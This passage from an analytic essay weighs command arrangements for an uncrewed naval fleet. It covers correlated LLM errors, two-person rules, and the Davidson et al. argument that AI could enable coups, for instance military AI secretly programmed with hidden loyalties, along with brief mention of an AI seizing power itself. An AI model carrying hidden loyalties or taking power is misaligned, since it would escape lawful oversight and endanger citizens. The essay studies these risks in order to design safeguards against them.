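Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by voting raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

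These experiments concern errors in code, but deciding whether a boat is hostile is more like answering a difficult question. Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A navy would naturally want the three best models it could get, and these would probably share more of their errors than weaker models would.

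Other tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. A majority vote can also be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

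This evidence comes from exam questions rather than radar tracks, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of naval controllers. A navy could also make its controllers differ more than these models do, by training them on different data and giving one a heat camera and another a radar. It could then measure how often they fail together, but very low rates would take too many trials to confirm. By the formula used earlier for clean trials, showing that a vote goes wrong less than 0.03% of the time takes about 10,000 trials without a wrong majority. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at such low rates no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

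### Two keys

The US Air Force's two-person concept is meant to stop anyone acting alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or carrying out an unauthorised procedure on one, according to President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that missile silos have two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, a standard that two copies of one AI model don't meet.

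Like the officer and the program in the earlier example, two controllers would both have to judge a boat hostile before any vessel in the fleet fired. If each controller misjudges 1% of harmless boats and 1% of hostile ones, and their errors are independent, the fleet fires on only 0.01% of harmless boats but fails to fire on about 2% of hostile ones (1 − 0.99²).

| Who decides | Harmless boat attacked | Real attack missed |
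|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Two that must agree | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Whether two controllers should have to agree before an attack depends on how many of the boats are harmless. Adding the second controller lowers the chance of attacking a harmless boat by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of missing a real attack by the same amount. If a wrongful attack kills six fishermen and a missed attack kills 25 people on a tanker, requiring agreement saves lives as long as harmless boats outnumber attackers by more than 25 to 6, or about four to one. That is almost certainly true in a busy strait with 200 harmless boats a day, but it may not be in a war zone that fishermen have abandoned.

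A majority of three looks better than either, but only because the table's figures are calculated as if the controllers' errors were unrelated. If the controllers always err together, every figure becomes 1%.

Requiring two keys also suits some weapons better than others. Keeping a missile in its silo is usually safe. Knight and Leveson mention that Sweden's railways ran two programs side by side around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. A train can stop at a red light, but a tanker with a missile on the way has no equivalent safe option, so missile defence should need no second key once an officer has activated its rules. Even the nuclear rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or the weapon's security.

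### People who could refuse

Involving several people in the use of force also protects a country from its own rulers. In late October 1918, with the war lost, German admirals ordered the fleet to sea for a last battle with the British. Sailors on several battleships refused, and some stokers put out the fires in the boilers. The mutiny spread to Kiel and grew into the revolution that brought down the Kaiser.

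Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers and officials to cooperate.
2. Some of them may refuse, which stops some coups and discourages others.
3. AI systems could do these people's work.
4. Someone who controls the AI could therefore seize power with very little help.

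Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him rather than the law. Someone could secretly program the software to be loyal to them, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. A single fleet controller would make the first two easier, because a plotter would have to corrupt only one system. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to look for hidden loyalties.

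Removing the crews takes away much of the protection, whoever is in command. The four destroyers in the earlier example have 1,360 people aboard. The forty uncrewed vessels that might replace them would have about 50 people in the command centre, so a ruler would need far fewer people to agree. With an AI in command, he might need only the handful who write its orders. The objection therefore applies both to removing the crews and to putting an AI in command, but the second step is more dangerous because it replaces the last people who could refuse.

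A fleet can help decide who governs a country, even though forty vessels at sea can't occupy its capital. In September 1955, Argentina's rebel navy shelled fuel tanks at Mar del Plata and threatened to bombard an oil refinery. President Juan Perón, who was also facing a revolt in the army, gave up power within days.

The same episode supports a better reply, which is that officers have led many coups, while an AI commander that always obeyed the lawful government would have no ambitions of its own. In a country where the admirals threaten democracy more than the president does, giving such a system command of the fleet could make democracy safer. This depends on who decides which orders are lawful, and on whether the system could recognise an unlawful order from the president.

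Human refusal is also unreliable. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and his army went in under other officers. Software could in principle be stricter. For example, designers could program the vessels never to fire within their own country's waters, and nobody could frighten or bribe the vessels into breaking that rule. But whoever controls the updates could remove the rule from all 40 vessels overnight, which is faster and much easier to hide than replacing 50 officers.

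Readers who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how the danger of a person using AI to stage a coup relates to the danger of an AI seizing power for itself. One argued that a person who attempts such a coup probably makes the second danger worse, because he has to trust the AI with the job and can't easily have people control it at the same time. For a navy, this means that a second key held by a person guards against the AI controller as well as the ruler.

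The two-person rule for nuclear weapons restrains the crews who handle them, but not the American president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Requiring a second officer's consent before a fleet could fire would likewise do little to restrain a ruler who could choose that officer, unless the law protected an officer who refused.

### The strait under four arrangements

In the earlier example of the jammed strait and the unidentified fast boat, every arrangement lets the vessels communicate at short range and shoot down incoming missiles under rules set by an officer. The arrangements differ in how they treat the boat.

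| Arrangement | What happens to the boat | Reach of a flaw in one controller | Who could refuse an unlawful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI controller | The AI decides whether to fire | All forty vessels | Only those who write its orders |
| One AI controller, with a human key for weapons | The vessels block it, and the guns wait for an officer | All forty, but none fires at a boat without the key | The officer with the key |
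| Three AI controllers that vote | The fleet fires if two of them agree | None, unless another controller shares it | Only those who write their orders |
| Four local controllers under a human commander | The nearest group acts within limits she set beforehand | Ten vessels, if the programs differ | The commander and her staff |

A single controller acts fastest and coordinates the vessels best, but its mistakes also spread furthest before anyone notices. If a rival fleet also has a single controller, neither fleet has anything to slow a flash war, in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

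With a human key, much depends on where the officer is. If she is ashore, jamming the link stops the fleet from firing on boats. She could be on a crewed ship among the vessels, close enough for a short-range link. If some vessels wait five miles out, she has several minutes to look at an approaching boat before it reaches the tanker. But she is then in danger, and the enemy has good reason to sink her ship first. She can also turn the key before the jamming begins. Neros says its drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has already selected, even without communications. That works for an enemy warship she has identified, but not for a boat that nobody had seen when the jamming began.

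Voting works without a link to shore, and an intruder would have to capture two of the three controllers. It works best if the controllers come from different makers, use different sensors and sit on different vessels. If jamming also cuts off one controller, the other two may disagree, so the navy must decide beforehand whether a tie means firing or holding fire. Voting also makes it harder to say who is responsible, since the makers of the three controllers and the officers who approved them can all blame one another.

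Under the last arrangement, before the link fails, the commander authorizes each group of ten vessels to block and identify boats, but to fire only at a boat that fires first. The controllers divide up the work within their groups, and she is responsible for the limits she sets. If the boat runs along the boundary between two groups, each may leave it to the other, so they need a rule for which one responds. If the boat is carrying explosives and the vessels fail to block it, it will set the tanker on fire, because it won't fire first and so they aren't allowed to shoot at it.

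A navy can change its arrangement as conditions change. The officer on the crewed ship could keep the guns locked during a crisis. If war broke out, she could unlock them for six hours in an area that merchant ships and fishermen had left. During that time the fleet would in effect have a single AI controller, but few civilians would be at risk.
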